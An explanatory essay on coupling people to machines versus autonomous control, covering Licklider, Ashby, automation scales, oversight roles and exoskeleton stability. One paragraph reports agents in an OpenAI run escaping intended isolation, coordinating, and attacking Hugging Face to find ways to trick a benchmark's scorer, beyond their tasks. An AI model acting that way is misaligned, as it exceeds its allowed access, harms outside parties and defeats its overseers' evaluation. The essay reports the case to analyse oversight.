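# Human–machine coupling as an alternative to autonomous control: amplified human capability and human oversight

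## What does it mean to couple a machine tightly to a person?

Human–machine coupling is an exchange of signals in which a person and a machine each continually affect what the other does next. A driver and a car with power steering are coupled, as are a surgeon and a robotic instrument that follows her hand. Engineers contrast coupling with autonomous control, in which the machine chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without needing a person to make choices along the way. A thermostat works autonomously, as does an AI system that receives a task in the evening and delivers finished software in the morning.

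Much of the interest in coupling comes from the hope that it will preserve human aims and oversight while amplifying what people can do. Amplification means using a machine to enlarge the effect of a person's choices or actions while that person continues to direct them. The argument is that if the person's choices run through every step, the aims remain the person's, and the person keeps oversight, which is the ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and change or stop it in time. On this view, close coupling is a safer way to use powerful machines than letting them run alone. But close coupling does not guarantee that the person is in charge, and some of the earliest proposals had one without the other.

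### Feedback and tightness

When a driver turns the wheel of a car with electric power steering, a sensor in the steering column measures how hard she twists it, and a motor adds force in the same direction. As the front wheels turn, she sees the car's path change, feels the road's resistance through her hands, and eases off or turns further. This is a feedback loop, in which the result of each action informs the next. The driver controls the car's direction, even though the motor may supply most of the force.

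Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, break a control loop into an input (the perceived state), a reference (the desired state) and an output (the action that narrows the gap). In their example, a technician controls an industrial oven by reading the thermometer, comparing the reading with the temperature she wants, and opening a vent or adding fuel. An electronic controller can run the same loop with a sensor, a stored set point and a heater. Schrills and Franke offer these terms as a vocabulary for designers and leave tests of their predictive value to later work. The reference matters most in determining who is in charge. In power steering, the desired path exists only in the driver's head. Cruise control differs because the driver sets a speed once and the controller then holds it alone.

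Schrills and Franke define coupling as any exchange of signals through which people and machines can process information together, which includes some very loose arrangements. Coupling is tight when corrections are fast, frequent and detailed. A car at 108 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres in a second, so if the steering responded one second late, the driver would always be correcting for a place 30 metres back and would swerve from side to side. If she could touch the wheel only every ten seconds, the car would travel 300 metres unguided between corrections. Both her corrections and the feedback she gets from the car must be detailed. She could not follow a gentle curve using a wheel with only three positions, and a lamp that lit up when the car left its lane would not show her how far it had strayed.

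People and computers were coupled far more loosely than this in 1960. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) asked readers to imagine directing a battle with the computers of the day. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate. The computer then prints a 20-foot sheet of numbers that only suggest a tactic to try in simulation, and by then the battle is over. Nearly all the delay came from getting the question in and the answer out, so a faster processor would hardly have helped.

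Licklider's proposals followed from that problem. Computers were too fast and too costly to work with only one person at a time, so many users would have to share each one. Users would also need a better way to communicate with the computer than the electric typewriter, which was about the most immediate connection that generally available machines offered. He wanted a display surface on which person and computer could both draw graphs and write equations, each responding to what the other had drawn or written.

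### Who helps whom

When a person and a machine are tightly coupled, either may serve the other, and Licklider distinguished the two cases. He took the phrase "mechanically extended man" from a 1954 paper by J. D. North. In such a system the operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the criterion of success, while the machine extends an arm or an eye, as a crane does. Licklider contrasted this with "humanly extended machines", where engineers had tried to automate a whole job, fallen short, and kept people on for the parts they could not feasibly automate. He saw this happening in large computer-centred control systems, where the operators were there "more to help than to be helped".

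Licklider took the name of his own proposal, symbiosis, from biology. The fig tree depends on one insect for pollination, and the insect's larva feeds inside the tree's ovary, so neither can do without the other. Person and computer would likewise be dissimilar partners. The computer would take part in the thinking, even while the person was still working out what the problem was.

A "human in the loop" is not necessarily a safeguard, because the system may still be a humanly extended machine. A human in the loop is a person whose input the system needs before it can act or produce its result. A human on the loop watches a system that runs by itself and can step in to correct or stop it, as a controller does on a driverless metro line. In either role, a person may understand little and decide nothing important. A warehouse worker who fetches whatever item a screen names is in the loop, because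 the parcel cannot leave without her, but she has no say over what goes where. Schrills and Franke warn of a similar problem in AI design, where the human in the loop can become a static checkpoint, approving an output at one fixed place without taking part in the sensing and deciding that produced it.

Licklider based part of his case for symbiosis on a record he tried to keep, in the spring and summer of 1957, of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, which included finding information, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how the intelligibility of speech depends on the ratio of speech to noise, but no two experimenters had used the same definition or measure of that ratio. He spent several hours putting the data into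 comparable form, after which he could read off the answer in a few seconds.

Licklider admitted that one man's notes on himself are thin evidence, and they don't justify applying the 85 per cent figure to other people or other jobs. He was also embarrassed to find that he had been choosing what to attempt largely by how much clerical work it would take. This may be the more interesting finding, because if drudgery affects which problems a person chooses, a machine that removes it changes what she decides to do as well as how quickly she does it.

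Licklider proposed giving the clerical work to the computer. It would turn hypotheses into testable models, run them against data, simulate, plot, and carry out the routine operations between decisions. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, define the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely situations, which together are too common to neglect. Licklider expected that an analyst would have trouble separating the two contributions if the computer suggested a course of action that agreed with the operator's own intuition.

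Licklider did not expect close coupling between people and computers to last. People would set the goals "of course, at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider took this to leave perhaps five years for developing symbiosis and 15 for using it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate after that. He saw close coupling as a long and creative interim, so anyone who now proposes it as a permanent way to keep people in charge needs arguments that he did not supply.

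Licklider's remarks on language suggest how the interim of human–computer partnership might end. He observed that instructions to computers specify courses of action, while instructions to people specify goals. He saw two ways to let computers work from goals. Programmers could write software that devises its own procedures, or they could build a stock of routines for the operator to call up by name and combine during the work. An operator who combines routines makes a choice at every step, but software that devises its own procedures, as the AI agents of the 2020s do, can reach a goal without an operator present.

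### Cyborgs and augmented intellect

The word "cyborg" also dates from 1960, and its original meaning was narrower than today's. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) wanted to adapt astronauts' bodies to space instead of sealing them in an earthlike atmosphere. They coined the word for an organism whose added devices extend its self-regulation without conscious attention. In one example, a sensor reads blood pressure, a controller compares it with a reference value suited to conditions in space, and the difference determines how much of a drug the device releases. The complete loop was still a proposal, but researchers had already buried slow-injection capsules under the skin of rats, and some capsules could deliver as little as 0.01 millilitres a day for 200 days.

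Clynes and Kline argued that an astronaut who had to keep checking and adjusting equipment just to stay alive would be a slave to the machine. Their devices would leave him "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". Few couplings could be closer, yet the astronaut does not consciously direct this one. Whoever sets the reference value decides what pressure his body will hold. If an astronaut became psychotic and refused medication, Clynes and Kline even wanted a crewmate or staff on Earth to be able to trigger the injection remotely. Later writers broadened the term "cyborg" to include any person and machine joined so closely, whether physically, neurally or through software, that they work as one system.

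In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the American engineer Engelbart (1962) dealt only with conscious thought. He defined augmenting human intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it in the way she needs, and find solutions. He expected the quickest gains from giving people the "minute-by-minute services" of a computer with a screen, together with new working methods that took advantage of it.

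To illustrate such work, Engelbart described an imaginary architect at a display three feet across. The architect enters the line of an excavation, and the hillside on the screen changes. He specifies a floor slab and walls, examines and adjusts the structure, and asks the computer, which Engelbart calls his "clerk", for catalogue data. When he checks for sun glare, the computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect gets each result while he is still thinking about the question and can decide what to do about it, whereas Licklider's commander had to wait a week.

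Engelbart treated the trained person and her language, artifacts and methods as a single system to redesign. When he accepted W. Ross Ashby's term "intelligence amplifier", he said the amplified intelligence belonged to that whole system and denied that he was trying to raise anyone's native intelligence. Much then depends on the connection between person and artifact. In typing, finger movements drive key linkages, but these only connect two deeper processes, the person's choice of a word and the machine's printing of it in ink.

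Engelbart tested how much the connection between person and tool matters by making it worse. With a pencil fastened to a brick, people wrote more slowly and less precisely, had to write larger if they hurried, and had tired arms by the second copy. He speculated that a civilisation with no better pencil would have kept different records and attempted fewer long arguments. The test shows only that a clumsy tool makes handwriting worse, and Engelbart claimed no more than "a little intuitive substantiation" for his larger hypothesis, that the means of handling symbols affect how people think. If he was right, a computer that helps someone carry out her plans will also change the thinking behind them.

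### Present forms

Present forms of coupling differ in how close the machine comes to the person's own thinking. An ordinary tool, such as a drill or a calculator, stays outside the body and does nothing until someone uses it. An exoskeleton is a powered frame that the wearer controls by moving her own limbs. General Electric's Hardiman was an early attempt from the 1960s. In *Handyman to Hardiman*, Mosher (1967) hoped to combine man and machine into an "intimate, symbiotic unit". An interactive language-model interface works on the person's words and ideas. The language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, proposes a sentence, a plan or a piece of code, and the person accepts it, edits it or asks for something else. A brain–computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain to control a machine, writes signals into the brain, or does both.

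This order does not match how tightly each machine is coupled to a person. An exoskeleton must respond within a small fraction of a second or its wearer will stumble, while a person may wait several seconds for a language model's reply and then spend minutes reading it. A BCI may be implanted in the brain yet transmit only cursor movements.

The same language model can also work with hardly any coupling. Once developers connect it to software that runs commands and returns the results, it can serve as an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. A person who delegates to an agent hands over a task and receives the result, and the machine makes the choices in between. Agents now run this way for days at a time, with someone on the loop at best.

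In July 2026 a set of such runs at OpenAI ended in a break-in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were mistakenly made impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find clues about how to trick the benchmark's scoring program, although they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Many of the runs stopped on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face locked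 out the remaining agents on 13 July. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so it does not establish how closely anyone was watching.

If a person had needed to choose each agent's next step, no such swarm could have formed. OpenAI also could not have run the experiment on anything like that scale, because nobody has the staff to direct tens of thousands of agents by hand.

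## How does amplifying a person differ from automating control?

A person can direct only so much of a machine's work step by step. W. Ross Ashby, the English psychiatrist whose term "intelligence amplifier" Engelbart accepted, hoped to get past that limit. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, argued that people of ordinary ability could build a machine to solve problems beyond them, including those of a whole economy. His design amplifies what its builder puts in but runs without the builder, so a machine can amplify a person in Ashby's sense and still be autonomous.

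### Intelligence as selection

Ashby compared amplifying intelligence to amplifying muscle power. The real gain in power came from the steam engine, centuries after the Romans could have tried to breed stronger slaves. A workman in the 1950s had a thousand horsepower available, although his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one. Ashby remarked that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would let its user bring an IQ of a million to his problems.

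To amplify intelligence, Ashby needed a quantity he could measure, and he chose selection. On his account, merely producing ideas is easy. A child doodling at random may write cos²x + sin²x = 1. If someone recorded the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as binary symbols, every cubic centimetre of air would spell out that equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the child will just as readily write cos²x + sin²x = 2, and stops doing so only after learning some mathematics. Solving a problem therefore means selecting an acceptable answer from all the possible ones, and the amount of selection required depends on how many there are. Choosing one of N options takes log₂N bits, so choosing one of two takes one bit and choosing one of four takes two.

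Suppose Ashby needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of about 15.6 bits (log₂50,000). The one-bit choice has determined the 15.6-bit one, and Ashby counted this as amplification.

Amplification works in two stages: a person controls or selects something, which then does the larger task. A stoker who shovels coal into a furnace keeps all the wheels of a factory turning, even though he puts in less work than the machines give out, because the coal supplies the energy. Similarly, a gardener picks a sieve, and the sieve picks out the stones. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), a textbook on control and communication in animals and machines, explains that the extra output comes from a source other than the person. A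 crane driver's effort all goes into moving the controls, not lifting the load. Ashby compares the basic type of amplifier to a child who manages heavy loads "because his father is willing to lift them for him".

Bits measure how far someone has narrowed a set of possibilities, not how much the choice matters. Measured in bits, the secretary selects nearly sixteen times as much as her employer, yet nobody would worry about handing her part to a machine, because his one bit decides which plumber gets the work.

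### An amplifier that runs by itself

Ashby's proposal for the economy followed the same two stages. First the designer chooses the conditions he wants. Ashby suggested fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. Then the designer builds a machine and couples it to the economy through two channels. The machine receives information through one channel about whether the conditions hold. It sends an endless variety of changes into the economy through the other until the economy reaches a stable state that meets the conditions. Ashby likened this to a power of veto, with the machine rejecting state after state "without further reference to the designer". The machine is tightly coupled to the economy, while the person remains outside the loop.

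Ashby built a small working example, the homeostat, from four interacting boxes of components with four needles. A bystander could set the conditions inside any way he liked, and the machine would keep changing them until all four needles rested stably at the centre. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers without foreseeing which would work. This supports his claim that a machine can find a solution its designer did not have in mind, though the homeostat is far simpler than an economy.

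Searching at random might also take too long. With a thousand quantities to set and a hundred possible values for each, a machine that tried every combination at one a second would take a number of years almost two thousand digits long. If it could settle each quantity separately, it would need only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day. Ashby thought that social and economic problems often break into parts like this, but he admitted that nobody had properly explored the question.

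His simplest working case is a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day. Over a year that makes 36,500 corrections, each a one-bit choice between warming and cooling. If making a thermostat takes the owner 1,000 bits of selection, those 1,000 bits produce 36,500, an amplification of about 36 times. The owner can then leave the bath unattended for the year. A crane also amplifies its driver, but it moves cargo only while the driver operates it.

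Amplification in Ashby's sense is compatible with autonomous control, but the two differ in whether the person must keep making choices. In a narrower sense, amplification requires the person to keep directing the machine, so a crane is an amplifier but a thermostat is not.

Whether people are "needed" depends on which decision is meant, though. Ashby imagined twenty men who must keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They cannot work all the controls by hand, but they may manage if they become mechanics and maintain two thousand air conditioners. Their choices are still needed to keep the machines working, but not to set the conditions in a particular room on a given day. Ashby added that a doctor who kept the mechanics healthy might claim to be regulating the rooms as well, at a third level.

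### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety gives a reason not to keep the person in charge of every room. It says that whoever wants to hold an outcome steady needs enough different responses to match the different things that can disturb it. For example, a press photographer who meets twenty subjects, each needing its own exposure and distance, must have a camera with at least twenty settings if all the negatives are to come out alike.

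The proof uses a table with a row for each possible disturbance, a column for each response and an outcome in every cell. Suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that two different disturbances met with the same response always end differently. A regulator who wants the same outcome every time must then move to a new column at each row. Once he has used all the columns he has to go back to one of them, and that brings in a second outcome. With r rows and c columns, at least r/c different outcomes remain. Measured in bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

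variety left in the outcome ≥ variety of the disturbance − variety of the regulator

Suppose a plant can go wrong in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways, or 20 bits of variety, and its operator has 2¹⁰ (1,024) distinct responses, or 10 bits. However well she chooses, at least 2²⁰ ÷ 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different outcomes remain possible, which leaves 10 bits uncontrolled. If only one outcome is acceptable, a machine must regulate those 10 bits. Its responses must also combine with hers to produce new ones, because a machine that merely repeated her corrections would add nothing.

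She sometimes needs less help than this calculation implies. If all 1,024 remaining outcomes are tolerable, she needs no machine, and Ashby listed lowering one's standards as an option. The disturbances may be less varied than they look, because faults that seem independent often occur together. The plant may also absorb some of the variety itself. If, for any given response, each outcome can result from sixteen different disturbances, that removes another 4 bits and leaves 6. Otherwise, no invention can change the result, because it depends on which arrangements of a table are possible, not on the properties of machines.

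The law explains why the machine's share tends to grow as people take on larger tasks, since a person can supply only so many bits in a given time. It does not determine which bits the person should supply. In another of Ashby's examples, a husband rules that the new car must cost less than £1,000 and his wife makes the rest of the selection. She may well do most of the selecting, but only within his price limit. Counting bits alone would therefore be a poor way to measure the person's share of control.

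Ashby also separated control from regulation. A controller sets the target, and a regulator holds the outcome to it against disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control of the outcome while supplying very little information, perhaps one bit if there are only two targets. This is the best case for delegation, since a person who can state what she wants and has a machine that reliably delivers it loses nothing that matters to her. But if the machine is imperfect, the disturbances it misses affect the outcome, and a person who has supplied only the target cannot correct them one by one.

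Ashby also applied the law to dictators. He reckoned that Hitler, as a regulator, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly said his control over Germany was total. Ashby left it to the future to test this claim, and valued it mainly for being exact. The claim covers only what one man can regulate by himself, so a dictator whose officials hold the country to his targets may still get his way.

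### Levels of automation

Few real tasks come with a list of possible disturbances, so engineers usually place systems on a scale of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers the person every option, then a few, then just one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if she approves, and at level 6 it gives her a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then tells her, at level 8 it tells her only if she asks, and at level 9 it tells her only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts without regard to her.

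Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also noticed that a single number doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. They distinguished four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A system can automate each to a different level. A satellite navigation unit finds the car's position, works out the routes and recommends one, but it doesn't drive the car. A drill automates only part of the last function.

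Shneiderman (2020) made the more basic objection that a single scale from human control to computer autonomy makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. He treated the two as separate dimensions and urged designers to aim high on both, which he expected to produce more reliable, safe and trusted systems. Ashby's arithmetic supports the separation, because the 10 bits of regulation that a person supplies remain when a machine supplies 10 more. Power steering, for example, has a good deal of both human control and automation. It is harder to know whether a designer can achieve the same for a machine that makes plans, and separating the dimensions does not settle that question.

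Several recent schemes adapt the old scale to AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that some researchers grade an agent's autonomy by how well it performs, others by its role, and others by the user's role. Performance is a poor guide to who is directing, since a very capable model may do nothing until someone asks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, defines five levels by the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts organisations' own agents by risk, adopts these levels and defines each one. The user directs all of the agent's actions as an operator, and plans and acts alongside it as a collaborator. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver gives the go-ahead in specified risky situations, and an observer can only monitor.

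Even these roles describe a user on a particular task. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) bases its levels of autonomy on four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to break it into parts, to start it, and to change the collaboration itself. The same AI system may have one level of autonomy when it writes tests and another when it plans a release.

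### Gates and switches

All of these scales order systems by degree. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that the scales miss a difference in kind between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. They call the first role constitutive, because the process cannot produce a decision without her, and compare her to a gate. A person on the loop has a corrective role and is more like a switch, since the process produces decisions unless she steps in.

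On the older scale, the break falls between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the operator must approve an action before it happens, whereas at level 6 she only has a chance to veto it. The two jobs may look nearly the same while she is at the screen, but if she steps away, nothing happens at level 5 until she returns, while actions at level 6 go ahead without her.

As with Ashby's rooms, the person's role depends on the decision in question. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car whose driver must confirm each lane change, which makes her a gate for lane changes. The car chooses its own route around traffic unless she overrides it, so she is a switch for the route. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to be either, but if she can adjust its sensitivity beforehand, she has a corrective role that Baum and Laux call anticipatory. A person can also have a corrective role afterwards, for example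 by reading the logs each week and changing how the system will behave in future.

Ashby's designer, who sets conditions for the economy and leaves the machine to meet them, is a borderline case. He has an anticipatory corrective role if he can inspect the results and revise the conditions while the machine is in use. Otherwise, by Baum and Laux's criterion, he has only designed something.

Baum and Laux hold that oversight belongs to the corrective role, the switch, rather than to the gate. A clerk who must approve every decision but clicks "approve" without looking is a gate and oversees nothing. An overseer must be prepared to monitor the process and able to intervene. In their reading of European law, the wording of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, seems to call for a gate, and approval without review may satisfy it.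 They read the EU AI Act's requirement of effective oversight for high-risk systems as calling for a switch that someone is ready to use.

The difference is partly a matter of definition. A clerk who reads every case and refuses the bad ones is surely overseeing something, and Baum and Laux would say that she is both a working part of the process and its overseer. They allow this combination but think it is awkward, because someone who is part of a process has less distance from it.

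Their second distinction concerns how the person forms her judgement. In a complementary arrangement, the machine only adds information, and she could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means. In a hybrid arrangement, she thinks by means of the system, and her judgement could not have had the same content without the machine's way of representing the problem.

Whether people must act themselves or only supervise a machine, their judgment may rest on their own knowledge or be shaped by the machine. A judge who sees a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend must still pass sentence, and weighs the estimate against her own reading of the case. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display must also act for the operation to go on, but without the display she could not see what she is judging. A supervisor who watches warehouse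 robots on a dashboard uses his own knowledge of the warehouse to decide when to step in. A clinician in intensive care can override an AI system that raises alarms about patients, but after long use, its predictions have shaped her idea of what a dangerous decline looks like, and she relies on that idea even when she overrules the system.

Baum and Laux present these as illustrations and accept that the difference between complementary and hybrid is one of degree. They worry most about the clinician, who is there to catch the system's mistakes. To do that, she needs some judgement independent of the system, and long use of it weakens that judgement.

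### Three tests

One can apply these distinctions to an actual machine by asking what happens if the person stops, changes her mind, or disagrees.

When a carpenter lets go of a drill's trigger, the drill stops. Some power tools have a button that locks the trigger on, but even then the hole gets no deeper unless she pushes. Autocomplete, which proposes the next few words or lines as a programmer types, also stops when the programmer does. Its suggestion stays on the screen, and the file doesn't change.

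A coding agent, which writes and runs software to complete a task, may either amplify a programmer or automate control, depending on how she sets it up. She can have it ask before each command or let it work through the night without asking. Because the same product may be used both ways, the test applies to the setup, and a label such as "assistant" doesn't show how the agent is being used.

Changing one's mind is easy with the first two machines. The carpenter moves her hand, and at worst leaves a shallow hole in the wrong place. The programmer types a different letter and gets a different suggestion. With an agent, she has to notice that the task has changed, interrupt the agent, and explain what she now wants. Meanwhile the agent keeps working on the old task, and a new instruction does not by itself restore a deleted file or recall an email. The collaborator level in Feng and colleagues'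 *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is meant for this difficulty. It requires that control can pass from agent to user and back, and that both share an understanding of the work's progress.

This second test can give a different result from the first. A thermostat keeps working when its owner leaves the room, but the owner can quickly change its target by turning a dial. Autonomous control doesn't necessarily make a person's goal hard to revise. The difficulty depends on how quickly the machine adopts the new goal and how much it has done in the meantime that can't be undone.

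A carpenter has little to disagree with in a drill. The closest thing is the clutch on some models, which slips when the screw resists more than a set amount, and the carpenter can raise that limit by turning a ring. A programmer using autocomplete also has full authority, since she can freely ignore any suggestion. But she can compare a suggestion with her own view only if she already had a line of code in mind. If she was waiting to see what would come up, she has only the suggestion to go on, and she is closer to the hybrid case than she may realise.

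A user can refuse a coding agent's finished work, but to decide whether she should, she may have to read thousands of lines she did not write, perhaps guided by the agent's own summary. Based on the products public in June 2025, Feng and colleagues put the coding agents SWE Agent and Devin at the approver level. An agent at this level turns to the user when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs approval, and she may specify in advance when it should ask. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep her approvals meaningful and how the agent should recognise a consequential action she did not think to list. If the agent misses one, she cannot object until she sees the result.

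## How is control divided when person and machine act at the same moment?

An exoskeleton and its wearer move the same load at the same moment, so she can't take time to review the machine's work before accepting it, as a programmer can with an agent's work. The simplest way to divide control is to make the machine an amplifier, which multiplies whatever force the person applies and has no target of its own. The alternative is shared control, in which the machine also estimates what the person wants, and the motors carry out a mixture of her command and the machine's.

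### Hardiman

The US Army and Navy paid General Electric to develop the Hardiman exoskeleton from November 1965 to August 1971. It was supposed to let one person load cargo by lifting up to 1,500 pounds (680 kilograms) six feet high and carrying it 25 feet in ten seconds.

*Final Report on Hardiman I Prototype for Machine Augmentation of Human Strength* (Fick and Makinson, 1971) describes a machine made of two skeletons, one inside the other. It had thirty powered joints and weighed as much as the load it was meant to lift. The operator wore the inner skeleton, called the master, which moved with his limbs. The outer one, called the slave, carried the load. When he bent his elbow, a sensor measured the gap that opened between the two skeletons, and a hydraulic actuator bent the slave's elbow until the gap closed. The operator therefore set the reference position for the control loop by moving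 his arm.

The arms also sent signals back to the operator. Smaller actuators pushed against the master with one twenty-fifth of the force on the slave, so 25 pounds would feel like one pound and a full load would feel like 60. The designers wanted the operator to sense what he was handling, partly to keep him from applying too much force.

The legs had no direct force feedback. General Electric's *Machine Augmentation of Human Strength and Endurance* (1969) explains that with such feedback, a load in the hands would have sent false forces to the operator's hips. The designers relied on his sense of balance instead. He would feel the reduced load in his hands and shift his weight to stay upright, and the machine's legs would copy him. They had also considered seating him and letting him work the legs with pedals, which would have been easier to control but would have taken practice, like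 driving a car. The Office of Naval Research chose the standing design because it wanted control to be instinctive.

The first servos, which drove each joint towards the position of its counterpart, were stable only at low gain, where they responded weakly to any gap between the two. But the operator's forearm had at most an inch of clearance inside the machine, so the slave could not trail far behind him. In 1968 the engineers replaced the purely mechanical and hydraulic servos with electronically controlled ones. The new wrist lifted 400 pounds in tests and gave the operator enough force feedback to sense the load without tiring. The first complete arm ran in the summer of 1969 and, according to Fick and Makinson, met all its design requirements.

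The legs did much worse. Each joint worked on its own, but in one test the operator tried to extend the right leg further when it was already fully extended. The master came up against the slave and pivoted about the point of contact. The sensors registered the pivoting as a command, so the machine's knee folded and pulled him down. His instinct was to lift his hips and resist the machine, which strengthened the signal to fold. He could escape only by consciously lowering the master and rotating it the other way, faster than the slave was moving.

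Mechanical stops could prevent this fault, but other problems remained. When the engineers activated both legs together, with one foot clamped to the floor and the other in the air, the machine moved violently and uncontrollably, and they never confirmed the cause. With both feet on the ground, too many joints were under active control, and they worked against one another. For a final demonstration, the engineers put the operator on a seat after all. The legs made walking movements but could not balance or walk unsupported; a tether carried most of the machine's weight, and an assistant kept it from tipping. The engineers then attached the arms but never ran the complete machine.

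Fick and Makinson still considered the technical feasibility proven, and they wrote in their summary that the prototype lifted itself plus 1,500 pounds. Their test record supports only the narrower claim that one arm worked. The runaway knee also casts doubt on the idea that instinctive control keeps a person in charge, because the operator's movements determined what the machine did throughout, yet his reflexes made it do the opposite of what he wanted.

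### Why high amplification tends towards instability

The American engineer Kazerooni later worked on a similar idea, which he called extenders. *On the Role of Exchange of Power and Information Signals* defines them as robot manipulators that a person wears to increase her strength, while her intellect remains the central control system. Kazerooni contrasts them with an electric mixer. A cook sends the mixer information by pressing a button, but she supplies none of its power and cannot feel the load on the blades. A person wearing an extender gives it both power and information by pushing against it, and she feels a scaled-down version of the load. According to *Dynamics and Control of Robotic Systems Worn by Humans*, her physical power causes part of the motion, and measured forces drive the rest.

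This arrangement puts the wearer's body inside the feedback loop. Suppose a bump knocks the machine one centimetre to the right. Her arm resists like a spring and presses left against the force sensor. The sensor registers this force just as it would a deliberate push, so the motor amplifies it. Because sensors and motors take time to respond, the motor is still pushing left when the arm returns to its starting point, and the arm overshoots. Her arm helps produce the swings that follow, but she does not choose them. If each overshoot is half the size of the last, the swings shrink to 0.5 and then 0.25 centimetres and die out. If higher amplification makes each overshoot one and a half times the last, they grow to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 centimetres.

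Delayed force feedback adds energy to the loop on each swing. According to *Complex Stiffness Model of Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), the damping in a person's body removes this energy and so helps to keep person and machine stable. The shaking grows if the machine adds more energy than the body can remove.

He, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling and Loop Shaping of Single-Joint Amplification Exoskeleton with Contact Sensing*, show why a higher amplification factor makes the problem worse. In their model of a single elbow joint, the arm has stiffness k and mass m, the machine and its load have mass M, and the amplification factor is α. Two natural frequencies matter:

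arm and loaded machine: √(k / (M + m))

the same pair with the load made α times lighter: √(k / (M/α + m))

For an arm with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 1 kilogram, moving a machine and load of 9 kilograms, the first frequency is about 1.6 cycles a second. The second frequency is the same without amplification (α = 1) and rises to about 3.6 cycles a second with α = 9. Between the two frequencies, the motor's command takes effect late. The delay approaches half a cycle as the gap widens, and a correction that late pushes in the same direction as the movement it should oppose.

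A designer can avoid this band by making the machine respond less strongly, but then it amplifies only slow movements well. Kazerooni found the same trade-off between stability and performance in his analysis of extenders.

The wearer also changes from moment to moment. Clenching her muscles stiffens her arm and raises both frequencies, while relaxing lowers them. Researchers in He's group tested slow and fast movements, light and very heavy loads, and relaxed and clenched arms. A slightly aggressive controller brought the system to the edge of instability only when the arm was relaxed and the load was heavy, so a short trial with a tense volunteer could easily have missed the problem.

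It helps if the machine can track these changes. The exoskeleton in *Adaptive Compliance Shaping with Human Impedance Estimation* (2019) continually estimates the stiffness of the wearer's elbow and adjusts its force feedback to match. It stayed stable as the stiffness changed, and it could amplify faster movements than a design with fixed settings that had to be safe for every arm could. It became unstable when the experimenters gave it false information about the stiffness, so its extra performance depended on an accurate estimate.

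### Letting the wearer do the balancing

In leg exoskeletons, the wearer's body can instead hold the machine steady. *On the Control of the Berkeley Lower Extremity Exoskeleton (BLEEX)* (Kazerooni, Racine and colleagues, 2005) describes a machine that walked at 1.3 metres a second with a 34-kilogram payload. A computer works out from the machine's own movements what the motors should do so that the wearer feels very little resistance. The machine has no sensors to measure the forces between it and the wearer.

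It does this by positive feedback, which adds to a movement where ordinary control would oppose it. If L is the loop gain, meaning the fraction of each movement that the feedback adds back, then:

new sensitivity = old sensitivity / (1 − L)

With L = 0.9, the leg responds ten times as strongly to a push. But this factor depends on the small difference between L and 1, so the computer needs an accurate model of the machine. If the true loop gain is 10 per cent higher than intended, at 0.99, the leg responds a hundred times as strongly, and if it is 10 per cent lower, at 0.81, only about five times. Using an approximation for small errors, Kazerooni and colleagues calculate that a 10 per cent error in the model changes sensitivity by 90 per cent. Above L = 1, the machine's own loop would be unstable on its own.

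The wearer forms a second loop, which resists the movement and can keep the pair stable even then, within limits. In one example, the leg's true inertia is 20 per cent below its modelled value, which raises L to 1.125. The pair becomes unstable if the modelled inertia of the machine's leg is more than ten times that of the wearer's leg. A heavier person might be able to control a machine that would throw a lighter person about.

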